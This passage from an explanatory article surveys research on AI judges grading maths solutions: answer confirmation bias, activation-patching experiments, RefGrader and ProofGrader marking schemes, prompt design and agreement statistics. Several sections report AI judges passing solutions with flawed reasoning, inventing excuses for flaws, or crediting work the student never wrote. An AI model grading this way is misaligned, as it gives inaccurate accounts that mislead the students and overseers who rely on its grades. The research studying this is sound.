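The other four models, including GPT-6 Astra, fell between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine had difficulty specifically with solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Each could solve at least 94.7 per cent of the problems itself, gave full marks to at least 90.5 per cent of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4 per cent of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

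The comparison between people and models is imperfect because people graded only the easier, primary-school problems, and the models did worse on harder ones. People also marked down 16.9 per cent of the sound solutions, against at most 9.5 per cent for any model, so strict marking may explain some of the flawed solutions they caught. Subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of catches leaves people with 57.6 points, still ahead of GPT-5, with at most 48, but well behind the best model, Claude Fable 5, with at least 73.

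Counting every grade below 3 as a catch also gives a judge credit for a low grade with a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges comparing two answers can also reach the correct verdict by unsound reasoning. In one case, experts preferred one of two sets of advertisements and gave four reasons, including that the rejected set broke a 100-character limit. o3-mini made the same choice but gave none of the four reasons, and instead praised the preferred set's emoji.

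### Do judges just confirm the answer?

Sun and colleagues think that judges often find the right answer themselves and then check a solution less carefully if it agrees. They call this "answer confirmation bias." As part of their evidence, they had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the judges' reasoning and classify how each judge had worked. On many flawed solutions, the judge had solved the problem independently and then overlooked the flaw or invented an excuse for it. Judges rarely made such excuses when the answer was wrong.

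These classifications are somewhat rough. On a sample of 100, Haiku's labels matched a human reader's 73 per cent of the time on how the judge had worked and 75 per cent of the time on how it had treated the flaw. Some cases are debatable. One problem says that Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution does say that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, which is a valid check of the answer, though not a derivation.

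Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on four open models, whose inner workings researchers can examine and change. A language model represents each piece of text as lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The experiment used only flawed solutions that the model had already passed as correct:

1. The researchers made a copy of the solution in which the final answer was one higher, and so wrong.
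2. They ran the model on this copy and saved its activations at the answer.
3. They ran the model on the original solution, but replaced its activations at the answer with the saved ones.
4. They let the model continue and checked whether it now failed the solution.

They also tried simply changing the answer in the text. The table shows how often the verdict changed to "incorrect".

| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in all layers |
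|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% |

The steps were the same throughout, so the final answer has a large effect on the verdict. But a wrong answer is itself an error, and a judge should fail the changed solution even if it misses the flawed reasoning. In one printed example, gpt-oss-20b failed the changed solution because a coefficient in the answer was wrong, but didn't mention the invented principles used to justify it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a judge would check the steps more carefully if it couldn't see an answer. The judges weren't very good at checking answers either, as Qwen3-4B still passed about half of the changed solutions.

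Confirming the final answer can't be the only reason AI judges miss flaws. Many proof problems have no short answer to confirm, yet *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes judges that repeated a proof's flawed reasoning word for word and approved it.

Models trained to score each step separately have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues tested three of these process reward models, and the best caught 67.8 per cent of the VAIR flaws, compared with 93.8 per cent of the errors in solutions with wrong answers. They suspect that the training data is partly responsible. Developers often label a step by having a strong model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. The strong model can fill in a missing step, so a solution with a gap can still get good labels. If they are right, the final answer influences the step scores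 even though the judge never compares answers.

### Are shuffled and missing steps errors?

The VAIR scores also depend on treating all four changes as errors. Circular arguments are the clearest errors, and the models caught most of them. They did much worse on shuffled steps and worst on missing ones. People were near chance on missing steps too.

In one example, the task is to find how far Henry cycled between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The spoiled solution gives 60 − 20 = 40 miles left after the first stop, "so" 25 miles between the two. It omits the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission, attributed it to mental arithmetic by the student, and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as inventing an excuse, but many teachers would grade it the same way. The mathematicians in the studies of proof marking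 also disagreed about which omissions mattered.

The instructions were unclear about how to grade missing steps. They listed "logical leaps" as a reason for a grade of 1, but none of the explanations for the six graded examples mentioned a missing step. One example left out its last subtraction, but it got a 0 for inventing facts. The definition of a 3 required only accurate and complete answers, which Henry's solution arguably gives. Low scores on missing steps may therefore reflect disagreement about the standard as well as failure to notice the gaps.

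The instructions were much clearer about shuffled steps. One of the examples was a shuffled solution graded 1, so a judge that gave such a solution a 3 was not following the instructions. The example's grade is debatable, because a reader can put the steps back in order if every calculation is present and correct. Order matters more in a proof, where using a result before establishing it can hide a circular argument.

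The open models seem to have detected more shuffling than they penalized. A simple classifier that read their activations identified 84 to 93 per cent of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while the models gave failing verdicts to only 17 to 50 per cent. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the right answer overrode what the models had detected. Another possibility is that the models detected the disorder but judged it harmless. GPT-5.4 wrote of one shuffled solution that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw.

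These doubts make the headline scores harder to interpret, but the answer still affects the verdicts. In the experiment on open models, changing the answer overturned verdicts about equally often for every kind of flaw. VAIR also contains nothing quite like D's error, which is a false principle stated openly. The planted rules in Gull and colleagues' engineering study are closer to it, and the AI judges missed most of them.

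### What the answer should earn

There is a good case for full marks when people will use only the answer, as the rigger does. The case is weaker when nobody knows the right answer in advance, because bad reasoning is then a reason to doubt the answer.

Giving full marks for every correct answer also avoids relying on a fallible judge to assess the reasoning. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for unsound reasoning in right-answer solutions, and it flagged 93 of the 555 that people considered sound. Giving 0 to every flagged solution would have failed about one in six of the solutions people considered sound. Where bare answers earn full marks, penalizing a false reason again rewards leaving it out.

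For exams and feedback, it seems fairest to give marks only for the sound parts. The right answer then earns nothing by itself, but the solver keeps the marks for work that doesn't depend on the flaw. D gets 2 out of 4 this way on the additive scheme. The same approach can distinguish between Mang and colleagues' types. A solver who forgets to check that *x* isn't 0 might lose one mark, while one who assumes the key fact in a problem would lose most of them. One who makes an error in an unnecessary final check might lose none. But the judge has to decide which parts depend on the flaw, which is harder than deciding whether there is one.

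Giving no marks makes sense when the grade is meant to certify the argument. A proof that relies on a false lemma doesn't prove its theorem, even if the theorem is true. Giving no marks also makes sense when choosing solutions for students or models to learn from, since D's solution would teach them the equal-steps rule. Mang and colleagues used grades as rewards, training a model with marks for its reasoning instead of only its answers.

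But a zero should depend on the flaw's role in the argument. If the argument still holds once the flaw is corrected, as with the sign error in the final check, there is little reason to reject the whole solution. If the answer has no support without the flawed step, as with D's height or a miracle step, rejection is reasonable for these purposes. If the judge separately reports the answer, the flaw and what depends on the flaw, the user can choose among all three policies later.

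### Making the flaw easier to see

The simplest remedy is to write problems on which bad methods give wrong answers, as D's rule does on the 13 m ladder problem. For an existing problem, a judge could apply the solver's stated method to new numbers and see whether it still works. This should expose false rules like D's, but it wouldn't help with a missing step, and it appears to be untested as an instruction to AI judges.

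Another idea is to hide the final answer from the judge. This also appears to be untested, since Sun and colleagues replaced the answer with a wrong one but never removed it. It may not be enough, because a strong judge can work out the answer itself, and the last few steps often give it away. Deleting "17 m" from D's solution would leave √(64 + 225), and the judge would still see the correct height of 8 m. Something else would also have to check the last step.

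The opposite approach has better evidence. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference answer and a description of the six types of fault, and asked it to explain why any faulty method had still produced the right answer. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people had judged unsound, but it also flagged 93 that people considered sound, about a quarter of all its flags. It detected unsound solutions far better than GPT-5 did on VAIR, but the solutions and flaws were different, so the prompt may not explain the difference.

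Stricter instructions can increase false alarms. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, most models passed almost no flawed proofs when given a strict prompt. They may have found the errors, or they may have rejected most proofs without finding anything. To tell the difference, the researchers had another model compare each judge's objection with an error already identified in the proof. Tests that use solutions like D's need a similar check, so that a judge that marks D down for untidy notation doesn't get credit for spotting the equal-steps rule.

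## Setting up an AI judge that gives partial credit

A judge that finds a false step still has to decide how many points to deduct, and a model does this badly without more guidance. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only a problem, a solution and a general description of the 0 to 7 scale, and asked it to go through the proof, list the errors and give a grade. All the proofs came from AI models. One set had 90 solutions to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the list of candidates for the competition. The other came from MathArena, a website where human judges had marked models' solutions to 2025 Olympiad problems.

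The judge could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3, so most proofs that deserved 0 to 4 scored too high. On the MathArena set, its scores differed from the human ones by 2.32 points on average, which is worse than the 1.87 that would result from giving every proof the average human score. On the Shortlist set, the figures were 1.76 and 1.68. The judge's scores still correlated with the human ones, at 0.67 on MathArena and 0.60 on Shortlist.

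Mahdavi and colleagues offer a plausible reason: a judge can confirm a complete proof just by following it, but to assess how far an incomplete proof got, it has to work out where that approach leads. A model that can solve the problem one way may be unable to finish it another way.

### Building a scheme from reference solutions

RefGrader supplies the missing knowledge from correct solutions that people had posted on a maths forum. The model works through five steps, each in a separate call:

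1. Sort the reference solutions into groups that use the same main ideas in the same order.
2. Find the group closest to the new solution.
3. Break the reference solution from that group into its main ideas and the smaller steps each one needs.
4. Divide 7 points among the main ideas and set rules for partial credit.
5. List the errors in the new solution, including statements that contradict the reference, and score it by the scheme.

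Only the second and fifth steps depend on the new solution, so a developer can do the other steps once per problem and reuse the results. The grouping keeps solvers who take an unusual route from losing marks. For example, someone could find the height of the ladder from the angle at its foot, and a scheme written only for Pythagoras's theorem would have no mark for that.

Mahdavi and colleagues tried several versions of the fourth step. One gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. Another gives points for milestones, which are intermediate results the solver may reach by any route. A hybrid does both. They also tested a shorter version in which the judge sees a reference solution without a scheme being written.

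| Version | MathArena: mean error | Within 1 point | Shortlist: mean error | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare judge | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| Reference solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| Plain scheme | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| More points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 67% | 1.19 | 69% |
| Points for milestones | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |
| Hybrid | 1.50 | 61% | 1.36 | 63% |

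The reference solution alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from the scheme. How the scheme divided the points mattered less. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they tested weights. The hybrid may have done worse because its two principles conflict, since the difficulty of an idea is specific to one solution route, while several routes can share a milestone.

### What the scheme and the reference solution each add

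Ma and colleagues tested the same ingredients separately on 435 proofs, which three AI models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. For 41 per cent of the proofs, two experts marked independently, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the mean errors of six AI judges.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
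|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

For o3, the scheme alone accounts for 85 per cent of the total improvement. Every other judge did slightly worse with both the scheme and the reference solution than with the scheme alone. The prompts may explain this, since judges with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while judges with both could treat it as advice. Ma and colleagues also ran three of the judges with both documents and a strict prompt, and the errors were 1.095 for o3, 1.231 for Gemini and 1.266 for o4-mini, all a little higher than with the scheme alone. So there is little sign that a judge with a good scheme gains from seeing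 the reference solution too, probably because the scheme already contains what matters in the solution.

The two documents helped most on weak proofs. Without them, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It graded one Putnam proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7, but with both documents it found that a crucial inequality could fail and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose scores differed most with and without the documents, and 80 per cent had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error.

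The choice of model mattered even more than the documents. GPT-4o with both did worse than o3 with neither. All six models are now old, and cheap models have since caught up on the simpler task of passing or failing a proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave five newer judges a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open model, matched the human pass-or-fail decision on 87.5 per cent of 200 proofs, against 85.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundredth of the cost. Failing every proof would have matched on 71.5 per cent. But Opus's scores had a higher rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.72 against 0.62. For partial credit the expensive model still looks safer, though Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so the test provides little evidence about middling proofs.

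### Writing a scheme that a model will apply correctly

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write their schemes from the official solutions. Each scheme follows Chen's advice and has three parts: what earns points, what earns nothing and what loses points. The scheme for the 2025 polynomial problem, with its four checkpoints and three caps, is typical. It also takes off 1 point for small gaps, such as not using the fact that two roots differ, and gives nothing for merely stating theorems, working through examples or assuming a special case without justification.

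Some of the instructions for writing these schemes are worth copying. The main idea must be worth at least 4 of the 7 points. If a problem has several valid methods, each gets its own chain of checkpoints, and the solver gets points only from the highest-scoring chain. If several deductions apply to a proof, only the largest is taken. Arithmetic slips lose no points unless they break the argument.

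The experts judged about 85 per cent of the schemes reasonable but had complaints. Some schemes deducted points for minor calculation errors despite the instructions. Many gave points for just stating a lemma or formula, which one expert called the most significant problem. The schemes also tended to reward steps of the official solution and overlook weaker results that a solver might reach another way. On one USEMO problem, Chen's own scheme based partial credit on the strength of the bound the contestant proved, while the model's scheme divided the points among the steps of the official proof.

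Small faults in wording can also have large effects. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, used GPT-5.1 to mark short tests in two undergraduate courses in Brussels. An early scheme for a question about limits gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and the judge gave credit for any factorisation, even one unrelated to the limit. The researchers now prefer steps worth 2 or 3 points, so that one misreading can't decide the grade. They also name the acceptable alternative methods and replace "partial credit" with the exact conditions for earning it.

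On another of their questions, the judge agreed unusually little with one of the graders because both human graders had applied a step that the scheme didn't mention. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the schemes their experts had used. With the reference solution alone, o3's mean error was 1.330. Adding the original scheme reduced it to 0.964, while adding a new scheme from the same model and prompt reduced it to 1.156, and adding one that o3 wrote reduced it to 1.196. The new schemes therefore kept only between a third and a half of the original scheme's benefit.

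The new schemes were not necessarily worse. Suppose one scheme for the ladder problem gives 5 of 7 points for finding the height and another gives 4. If a solver finds only the height, a judge using one scheme can assess the solution correctly and still differ by a point from a human grader using the other. A teacher who wants an AI judge to reproduce an exam's marks therefore needs that exam's own scheme. The choice of scheme matters less for ranking solutions. One of the new schemes ordered the proofs slightly better than the original did, and the other slightly worse.

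Another reason to read these errors cautiously is that Ma and colleagues' experts could look at an AI-written assessment while marking, which may have moved their scores closer to the AI judges' scores.

### Strict and generous instructions

Ma and colleagues tested two prompts for AI judges. The strict prompt required judges to apply the grading scheme as written, while the flexible one let them give equivalent credit for other valid methods. Compared with the flexible prompt, the strict one raised o3's mean error from 0.964 to 1.095 but lowered it for o4-mini (1.367 to 1.266) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.342 to 1.231). The researchers conclude that strong judges can use flexibility well but weaker ones need firmer guidance.

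A simpler explanation is that the strict prompt lowered all three judges' average scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points. With the flexible prompt, o4-mini and Gemini scored proofs 0.76 and 0.63 points too high on average, so lower scores brought them closer to the experts. o3 had almost no bias to correct, and the strict prompt made it too harsh. Better understanding should also have improved the weaker judges' ranking of the proofs, but the ranking got worse for all three judges.

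In Sapkota and Murshed's exam study, the judges were instead too harsh under strict instructions. Under the more generous instructions, the judge could give credit for valid mathematical ideas even when the notation or presentation was imperfect, but it "must not infer reasoning that is not present". The table shows the mean error per question and for the exam total.

| Judge | Question: strict | Question: generous | Total: strict | Total: generous |
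|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

Generous instructions reduced the error for every judge. The strict marking was also one-sided. Over the exam's seven questions, errors of 2.29 points each add up to 16.0, and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's totals were off by 15.96, so its errors on different questions hardly ever cancelled out. Even with generous instructions, most of its errors seem to have been in the same direction, since seven errors of 1.87 points add up to 13.1 and its totals were off by 11.25.

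The result probably overstates how well the generous prompt works, because Sapkota and Murshed wrote it after seeing the strict one fail and appear to have tested it on the same exam. With the generous prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on the last question rose from 2.61 to 2.93. Averaged over the questions, no judge matched the human mark exactly on more than 22 per cent of answers under either prompt.

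So AI judges were too generous to proofs by AI models and too harsh on students' exam answers. Mahinpei and colleagues also found their AI judge harsher than teaching assistants on student work. The difference may come partly from the writing, since models tend to produce polished proofs whose errors are hard to spot, while students leave out words and use notation loosely. Human standards also differ, since Olympiad graders give little credit for partial progress and course graders often give a good deal. Before choosing between a strict and a generous prompt, a developer should have the judge grade a few solutions that people have already marked, and see whether its scores are too high or too low.

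That bias can change with the model version. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which reuses the RefGrader method, found that Gemini 2.5 scored the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 with identical schemes. The older version gave partial credit to work that the newer one scored at 0, but gave 7s less often. The human grades were closer to the newer version's. Marks from before and after a model update are therefore not comparable unless someone regrades the old work.

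### Repeated runs and extra stages

The same judge can give the same proof different scores on different runs. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof with both documents. Single runs had an average error of 0.981, and taking the median of the five scores reduced this to 0.926. The mean was better for ranking the proofs, probably because fractions break ties.

That gain is modest for five times the cost. For most versions of their judge, Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from averaging runs. Averaging four different versions worked better, reducing the error on the Shortlist set to 1.11. Noisier judges gain more from averaging runs. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, one run of a Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.563 with human grades, and the mean of five runs had a correlation of 0.726. Averaging does not remove a bias that every run shares, just as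 it does not remove one shared by a team of human markers.

How to combine the runs depends on whether marking too low or too high is worse. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues gave students the highest of five scores, to protect them from undermarking, and had a person check each one. The median would have agreed better with the human graders in 9 of 12 comparisons. For pass-or-fail decisions, Grayzel tested two ways of combining three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs. When all three had to pass a proof, 85.5 per cent of the passes were right, against 74.4 per cent with a majority vote. But only 77.7 per cent of the good proofs passed when all three had to agree, against 91.2 per cent with a majority vote.

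Splitting grading into stages has worked less well. Ma and colleagues had judges first decide whether a proof was correct and list its errors, then give a score in a second call. This reduced the grading error for o4-mini from 1.367 to 1.245 and for DeepSeek-R1 from 1.357 to 1.299, but increased it for o3 from 0.964 to 1.065. As with the strict prompt, all the judges gave lower scores, which helped only those that had been too generous. Asking a judge to criticise its own grade and then reconsider made little difference to o3's grading and made o4-mini's slightly worse.

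RefGrader also has several stages, and they helped a lot, probably because the early ones produce a scheme that gives the judge something new to work with, which a second look at the same proof does not. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate judge that argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly rates those arguments. They report 14 per cent less grading error than with ProofGrader.

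### Four mistakes in weighing errors

Ma and colleagues called their best overall design ProofGrader. It uses o3 with both documents, the flexible prompt and several runs. Its scores were more than a point too high on 10.8 per cent of proofs and more than a point too low on 12.2 per cent. The team read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' score by 2 points or more. Four of the problems they describe concern how much weight an error gets.

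ProofGrader often mistook a fatal flaw for a small gap. One proof relied on the false claim that a certain expression is never negative. The whole method fails without that claim, but ProofGrader tends to treat such claims as true but unjustified. It also gave too much credit to proofs that had all the sections and lemmas suggested by the scheme. The judge should therefore look for a counterexample before it calls a general claim unjustified. If the claim is false, it should check what remains of the proof without it. RefGrader's prompt similarly requires the judge to trace every later step that uses an error. Clear descriptions of the score levels may also help. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests the grading of university-level proofs, reserves 0.25 out of 1 for fundamental logical failures and 0.9 for oversights in the exposition.

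It also penalized some flaws twice. One conceptual error can stop a proof from earning several checkpoints and then trigger a deduction for a major error, which can reduce the score to 0 even if the solution made real progress. Applying only the largest deduction doesn't prevent this, because the other loss comes from the missed checkpoints. The judge should number each original error and not deduct points for one that has already caused a missed checkpoint. A cap on the total score is less of a problem, because it has no effect on a proof that already scores below it.

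Abandoned attempts also caused undermarking. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but ProofGrader considered everything and gave very low scores. Ma and colleagues had told the scheme writer that only the best of several proofs should count, but the judge's prompt didn't mention this. The scheme writer could also cap the score for contradictory claims, and an abandoned attempt will often contradict its replacement. The judge should begin by identifying the argument the solver finally relies on. But if the solver offers two conflicting arguments and withdraws neither, the judge shouldn't just pick the correct one.

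Finally, ProofGrader sometimes treated a trivial fault as a break in the proof. In a valid geometry proof by o3, one point was mislabelled, and the judge considered all the later angles and lines unproved. The judge should instead correct the label and check whether the rest holds. Scheme writers can also list harmless omissions in advance. For example, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues told their judge not to penalize students for leaving out complex solutions.

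These remedies follow from the failures, and only the tracing in RefGrader has been part of a published comparison covered here. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't measure what the tracing adds by itself.

### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

ProofGrader also came close to the experts' own choices when it picked from 16 proofs. For that test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464.

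Even the best possible choices averaged only 4.62 points, so many problems had no perfect proof among the 16, and the judge often had to choose between incomplete ones. Partial credit helps it make that choice. For example, Ma and colleagues describe a proof for the fourth problem of the 2025 IMO that experts scored at 6. A judge with the fine scale also gave it 6, noting a minor arithmetic slip. A right-or-wrong judge rejected it because of one incorrect inequality and one false side claim.

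But we can't attribute the whole difference between the right-or-wrong judge's average of 2.48 and ProofGrader's 4.14 to the fine scale. ProofGrader also used a marking scheme and took the median of five runs, while the right-or-wrong judges had at most a reference solution. Fine scoring with neither a scheme nor a reference solution did clearly worse than fine scoring with a scheme. A fairer test would give the right-or-wrong judge the same scheme, run it five times and rank the proofs by how often they pass.

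The test also doesn't show that the points are right, because the choice depends only on which proofs score highest. It is good evidence for using partial credit to select proofs, but an exam candidate also needs the points themselves to be accurate.

### A prompt and an output format

For the ladder problem, a marking scheme along these lines could read as follows:

- Height: 1 mark for a valid method, and 1 for the correct value by that method.
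- Cable: 1 mark for a valid method, and 1 for the correct length. A height that is wrong only because of a slip still allows the second mark.
- No marks for the final answer alone, a diagram or the name of a theorem.
- At most 1 mark in total if the height rests on a false rule or has no working.
- Accept trigonometry. Ignore missing units, and don't require the solver to say that the cable runs straight out from the wall.

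The cap covers missing working as well as false rules, so D can't gain a mark by deleting the sentence about equal steps.

The judge gets the problem, this scheme, the solution and these instructions:

1. Find the argument that the solver finally relies on, and ignore attempts that the solver withdrew.
2. Quote each error where it starts. Check later steps using the solver's own values, and don't list a step that is wrong only because of an earlier error.
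3. Test doubtful general claims with examples. Call a claim false only if you can show why, and call it a gap if it is true but needs a reason.
4. For each error, state its kind, what depends on it and what would repair it. Write "unclear" if the working fits more than one explanation.
5. For each mark in the scheme, quote the work that earns it or say what is missing. Give equivalent credit for other valid methods, but none for reasoning that isn't on the page.
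6. Charge each error once.
7. Say whether the final answer is correct, and flag the solution if the scheme doesn't fit it.

The output for B and D would look like this:

| Field | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error starts | "100 − 36 = 54" | the rule about equal steps |
| Kind | slip | conceptual |
| What depends on it | the values of the height and the cable | the reason for the height |
| Repair | redo the subtraction | find another method for the height |
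| Height: method, value | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cable: method, value | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cap | none | 1 |
| Score | 3 | 1 |
| Final answer correct | no | yes |
| Flag for a person | no | no |

A program should add the marks and apply the cap, as in the workflow that Sapkota and Murshed propose, so that the judge can't adjust the total to fit its overall impression. They also have the judge report its confidence from 0 to 100 and flag ambiguous cases. These flags help people decide what to read first, but they won't catch every mistake. About 3 per cent of GPT-5.1's scores in the Brussels tests were far from the human ones, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no level of disagreement between runs that reliably separated real mistakes from harmless variation. A judge can also be wrong about a particular proof even when its average scores correlate strongly with human averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical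 Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between an AI judge's average scores for 14 models and the human averages on two sets of problems, but still recommends that people verify individual grades.

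## Checking the judge against human graders

The usual way to check an AI judge is to have it grade solutions that people have already marked, then summarize the differences between its grades and theirs in a few statistics. A judge can do well on most of these statistics and still misjudge how severe the errors are.

Suppose human graders mark eight proofs, each out of 7. They give 6 to each of the four proofs that contain only a slip and 2 to each of the four that contain a conceptual error. Judge X gives 5 to each proof with a slip and 1 to each proof with a conceptual error. Judge Y gives 5 and 3, respectively.

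| Statistic | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Average for slips minus average for conceptual errors (people: 4) | 4 | 2 |

X scores everything one point too low. Y scores slips too low and conceptual errors too high, which halves the difference between them. Only the last row shows this directly, and calculating it requires sorting the proofs by type of error first. Any report on a judge should therefore give its average score for each type of error next to the human average.

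### What each statistic hides

Mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, doesn't show whether the judge is harsh or generous. Bias, the average of the judge's score minus the human score, does, but opposite errors cancel. Y's bias is 0 because it scores every slip one point lower than the human graders do and every conceptual error one point higher.

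Within-one agreement is the share of solutions on which the judge comes within a point of the human score. It can be high even for a judge that can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones. On the MathArena proofs that Mahdavi and colleagues used, giving every proof the most common grade would have achieved 56 per cent within-one agreement, while their bare judge achieved 32 per cent.

QWK corrects for chance and squares the differences, so large ones count much more:

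QWK = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is the average squared difference when every judge score is paired with every human score, regardless of which proofs they belong to. For X, this pairs 5 with 6, 5 with 2, 1 with 6 and 1 with 2. The squared differences are 1, 9, 25 and 1, so the chance figure is 9. The average squared difference for the actual pairs is 1, so QWK is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. For Y, the chance figure is 5, and QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

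QWK does penalize Y, but it also penalizes plain harshness. A third judge that gave 4 and 0 would keep the full 4-point difference and get only 0.67, less than Y. QWK also depends on the sample. If nearly all the proofs deserve the same grade, it can be close to 0 even when the graders nearly always agree. Suppose two graders mark 20 proofs, and each gives a 7 to one proof and 0 to the rest, but they give the 7 to different proofs. They agree exactly on 90 per cent of the proofs, but their QWK is −0.05.

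The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC2 to resist this paradox. The argument, set out in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, is that graders guess only on hard cases, so a formula that treats every grade as a possible guess misjudges how much agreement is due to chance. Gwet (2014), in *AGREE.COEFF2.R*, a script for statisticians, calculates AC2 as follows:

AC2 = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

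*p*ₑ = *T* × (sum of *s*(1 − *s*) over all grades) / (*q*(*q* − 1))

With quadratic weights on a 0 to 7 scale, each pair of grades has a weight of 1 minus the squared difference divided by 49, so two identical grades get a weight of 1 and a 7 paired with a 0 gets a weight of 0. *p*ₐ is the average weight over the proofs. *T* is the sum of the weights for all possible pairs, about 50.3 here, and *q* is the number of possible grades, 8. For each grade, *s* is its share of all the scores given by the judge and the human graders.

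X and Y get the same AC2 because *p*ₑ depends on how evenly the scores are spread over the grades, not on how far apart those grades are. So AC2 doesn't detect Y's fault. AC2 is 0.89 for the 20 proofs, although the two graders never agreed on which proof deserved a 7.

Readers should check which formula produced a published AC2. Mahdavi and colleagues print a weighted version of an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which gives 0.88 for X and 0.80 for Y. With quadratic weights, Scott's pi can't exceed QWK. Yet they report an AC2 of 0.479 and a QWK of 0.427 for the same judge, so their AC2 probably came from a different formula.

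The weights are also a choice, and AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data* gives no rule for choosing them. For one set of ratings in Gwet's handbook, kappa is 0.48 if every difference counts as total disagreement and 0.74 if near misses get some credit. The weighted version of Gwet's coefficient is 0.82 for the same ratings.

### Planting errors in correct proofs

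One way to know what is wrong with a solution is to plant the error yourself, as Ospanov and colleagues did in a study released in October 2026. They took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with reference solutions and marking schemes from MathArena. For each test case, they picked a target grade at random and put errors in the reference solution so that it would earn that grade under the marking scheme. An error in a fundamental step usually lost the points for later steps as well. The set, called Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions, all made by hand.

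The 48 solutions contain 71 planted errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Many solutions contain more than one error, and a judge's total score doesn't show how much it took off for each. The main results also pool all the error types, so they can't show whether a judge behaves like X or like Y.

Two people graded the solutions independently. They gave the same grade 58 per cent of the time and were within a point of each other 85 per cent of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues used a QWK of 0.70, a guideline from educational testing, as the minimum for an automatic grader. The AI judges scored below that even with the reference solution, the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 runs. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best judge reached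 0.53.

The table shows the averages of single runs for six of the 20 models.

| Judge | QWK with documents | QWK without | Mean absolute error with | Mean absolute error without | Bias with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 2.15 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.51 | 1.66 | +0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.62 | 2.06 | +1.37 |
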